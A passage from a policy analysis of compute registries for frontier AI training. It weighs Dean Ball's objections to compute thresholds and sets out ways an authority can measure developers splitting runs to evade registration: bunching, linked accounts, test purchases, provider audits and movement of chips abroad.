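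The argument most relevant to splitting is that registration makes evasion harder. An unregistered developer has to manage more contracts, accept slower training and trust more people with the secret. Seferis and Fist count delay as success for this reason. But the argument has limits, because the price of smuggled chips shows that a sufficiently motivated buyer can absorb a very large markup.

### The case against

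Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, sets out the main objections in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay published in Hyperdimensional in autumn 2024. He accepts that a compute threshold was a reasonable way to get four or five large companies talking to the government, but he objects to using one for anything lasting or costly.

His first concern is the burden on honest developers, including the startups that a fixed threshold will cover as computing gets cheaper. Lawmakers have partly addressed this with revenue tests, which create the gap described above. Hadfield and colleagues would instead ask for very little, since their registry would not necessarily require anything beyond disclosure. That answer is weaker for a registry that also needs records from smaller customers to catch splitting.

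Ball also argues that a registry will miss people determined to evade it. He points out that a customer check with a compute threshold gives anyone who wants to avoid it "precise instructions for how to do so." This objection holds for a threshold that applies to each facility separately. It is weaker against a registry that adds up use across facilities, because a developer then has to hide its identity as well as divide its work.

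In describing his scenario, Ball acknowledged that he did not know whether a developer could split training among data centers belonging to different companies, how many sites it could use, how far apart they could be or whether different types of chip would work together. Much of that uncertainty remains at 10^26 FLOP, although researchers have since trained much larger models with distributed methods. His prediction that these methods would improve was better supported, because large companies short of power, universities short of chips and Chinese developers under export controls all wanted them to.

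His most lasting objection is that compute is becoming a less reliable proxy for danger. He notes that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on important tests within 18 months, though GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion. He also thought OpenAI's first reasoning models would probably have fallen below SB 1047's threshold, although the bill was meant to regulate the next generation of models.

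How useful a registry is depends on its purpose. The leading developers are still buying much more computing every year. OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, which would make little sense if small runs could produce equally good models. A large run is therefore still a good sign that a developer is working at the frontier, and a registry can help identify such developers. But a developer without a large run may still be dangerous, so an authority would be wrong to treat unregistered models as safe.

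Ball finally warns that trying to control AI may drive its development into hiding, as prohibition did with drugs. The medicine registries offer some support for this, since some buyers appear to have moved to other states or products. But the strength of the effect depends on what a developer avoids by hiding. Ball wrote mainly about laws that impose substantial burdens, while Hadfield and colleagues propose little more than disclosure, so they disagree less about registration itself than about what governments will later add to it. However, Hadfield and colleagues describe registration as a foundation for licensing if the need arises. A developer that expects licensing may therefore hide now, even if registering is almost no burden.

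Judging by these arguments, a light registry probably deters developers with little to hide, and more burdensome registration probably gives the others more reason to evade it. A drafter can avoid some of this trade-off by using provider checks to make evasion harder instead of adding duties for developers who register.

### What an evaluator can measure

#### Bunching below the threshold

If customers change their behavior to avoid registering, an unusually large number should appear just below the threshold. Economists look for this pattern in tax data. They use the counts in surrounding ranges to estimate how many people should fall in each range, then compare that estimate with the actual count.

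Suppose we expect about four customers to use between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, based on use in neighboring ranges, but the registry lists nine. Chance alone would produce nine or more about 2 percent of the time. If the authority later lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 and the cluster moved to just below the new threshold, the rule would almost certainly be the cause.

Some customers just below the threshold may have lawfully trained a smaller model to avoid paperwork, so bunching there shows that people respond to the threshold, but not that they split their use across providers. Looking for bunching also misses a run split across four providers at half the threshold each. An evader who knows that officials look just below the threshold has good reason to stay well below it. To detect bunching at all, the authority needs data on customers below the threshold, which a registry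 limited to those above it won't have.

#### Linked accounts

A raw count of the groups of accounts found to belong to one customer is hard to interpret, because it rises both when evasion increases and when investigators work harder. Counting customers who use several providers is no better, because the leading developers would rank highest. Anthropic, for example, rents from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and xAI.

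Two separate searches can give an idea of how many groups remain hidden. Suppose a search of ownership records finds 12 linked groups, a search for similar jobs finds ten, and six groups appear in both. If the searches are independent:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The two searches found 16 different groups, so about four remain unfound. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if some evaders are good at avoiding both searches, as careful evaders would try to be. The estimate is also unstable with such small numbers. If the searches had only three groups in common, the estimated total would be 40 instead of 20.

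#### Test purchases

In controlled purchases, officials or contractors use supervised identities to split related orders across several providers, and the evaluator counts how many of these splits the system detects. The authority knows the total because it arranged the splits, whereas the number of real evaders is unknown. If the system detects 16 of 20 splits, the detection rate for such tests is 80 percent, with a likely range of about 56 to 94 percent. Even detecting all 20 would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 14 percent.

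Running the chips would be expensive, since one share of the example run costs $35 million. The authority could instead cancel each test order after the provider has approved the customer and checked the registry. This would test identity checks and matching, but not whether a provider can recognize training on its machines. Testing that requires smaller jobs that actually run. Staff at the providers should not know which orders are tests. The tests should also vary in difficulty, because a provider that catches clumsy false identities may still miss convincing ones.

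A modest number of tests each year could deter evasion as well as measure it. Providers have more reason to check suspicious orders if they know that any of them may be a test. If the authority publishes a high detection rate, developers may expect to be caught. Publishing a low rate would have the opposite effect, so the authority might delay publication until it had fixed the weakness.

#### Audits of provider reports

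A provider might leave out orders by mistake or to keep a customer. An auditor can compare its reports with its invoices, and then with its capacity in case the invoices are incomplete too. A provider with 50,000 H100s can supply 108 million chip-hours over 90 days. If it reports 70 million rented, 20 million for its own use and 8 million idle, 10 million are missing. At 40 percent utilization, those hours would provide about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold for a model.

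An auditor needs an outside source for the number of chips, such as the manufacturer's sales records or import declarations. Power bills can help test the claim that chips were idle. The audit should focus on large gaps, since thousands of small errors can add up to a poor accuracy score without hiding any important run.

#### Movement to uncovered routes

A fall in splitting is a success only if the computing hasn't moved somewhere worse. An evaluator can track the share of advanced chips that belong to registered providers, chip imports into countries without a registry, and how much more smuggled chips cost than legal ones. A rising premium suggests that evasion is becoming harder, provided that legal prices and demand have not changed much. Epoch AI reports that ordinary demand raised the hourly price of renting GPUs by about 30 percent in 2026, so the evaluator has to compare smuggled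 and legal prices from the same period.

Much of the movement away from registered providers will be innocent. If Anthropic starts training on chips it has bought, a registry of rented computing will cover less of its training even though no one has evaded it. The evaluator should ask who moved as well as how much computing moved. A well-known developer that buys chips and declares its runs creates only a gap in the provider records, but an unknown company that leaves a registered provider soon after an identity check deserves an inquiry.

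### When an authority finds few cases

Suppose an authority finds no split runs in its first year. Perhaps the registry deterred everyone who was tempted. Perhaps it missed them all. The number of cases can't separate these explanations, because:

expected cases found = number of splits × chance of finding each one

If the authority has an 80 percent chance of detecting each split run, finding none is good evidence that there were few, since even two would both escape detection only 4 percent of the time. If the chance is 5 percent, 20 split runs would all escape 36 percent of the time, and 50 would all escape 8 percent of the time. An authority with poor detection could therefore find no violations while developers split dozens of runs.

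A rise in cases is also ambiguous, because more developers may be splitting their use, or a new matching system may have begun to find those who already were. Test purchases help because they measure the chance of detection separately. If the registry still detects 80 percent of test purchases while cases fall from five to one, there were probably fewer splits, although with such small numbers luck could explain some of the drop. If the detection rate fell too, the drop in cases doesn't show whether splitting declined.

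Even when testing shows that splits are rare, the registry may not be the reason. Some developers never wanted to hide a run, and others may have bought chips or gone abroad instead. The evaluator can look for developers who did either in chip sales and imports. To account for those who never wanted to hide a run, the evaluator needs to know how large customers divided their orders among providers before registration began, which is possible only if providers kept the invoices.
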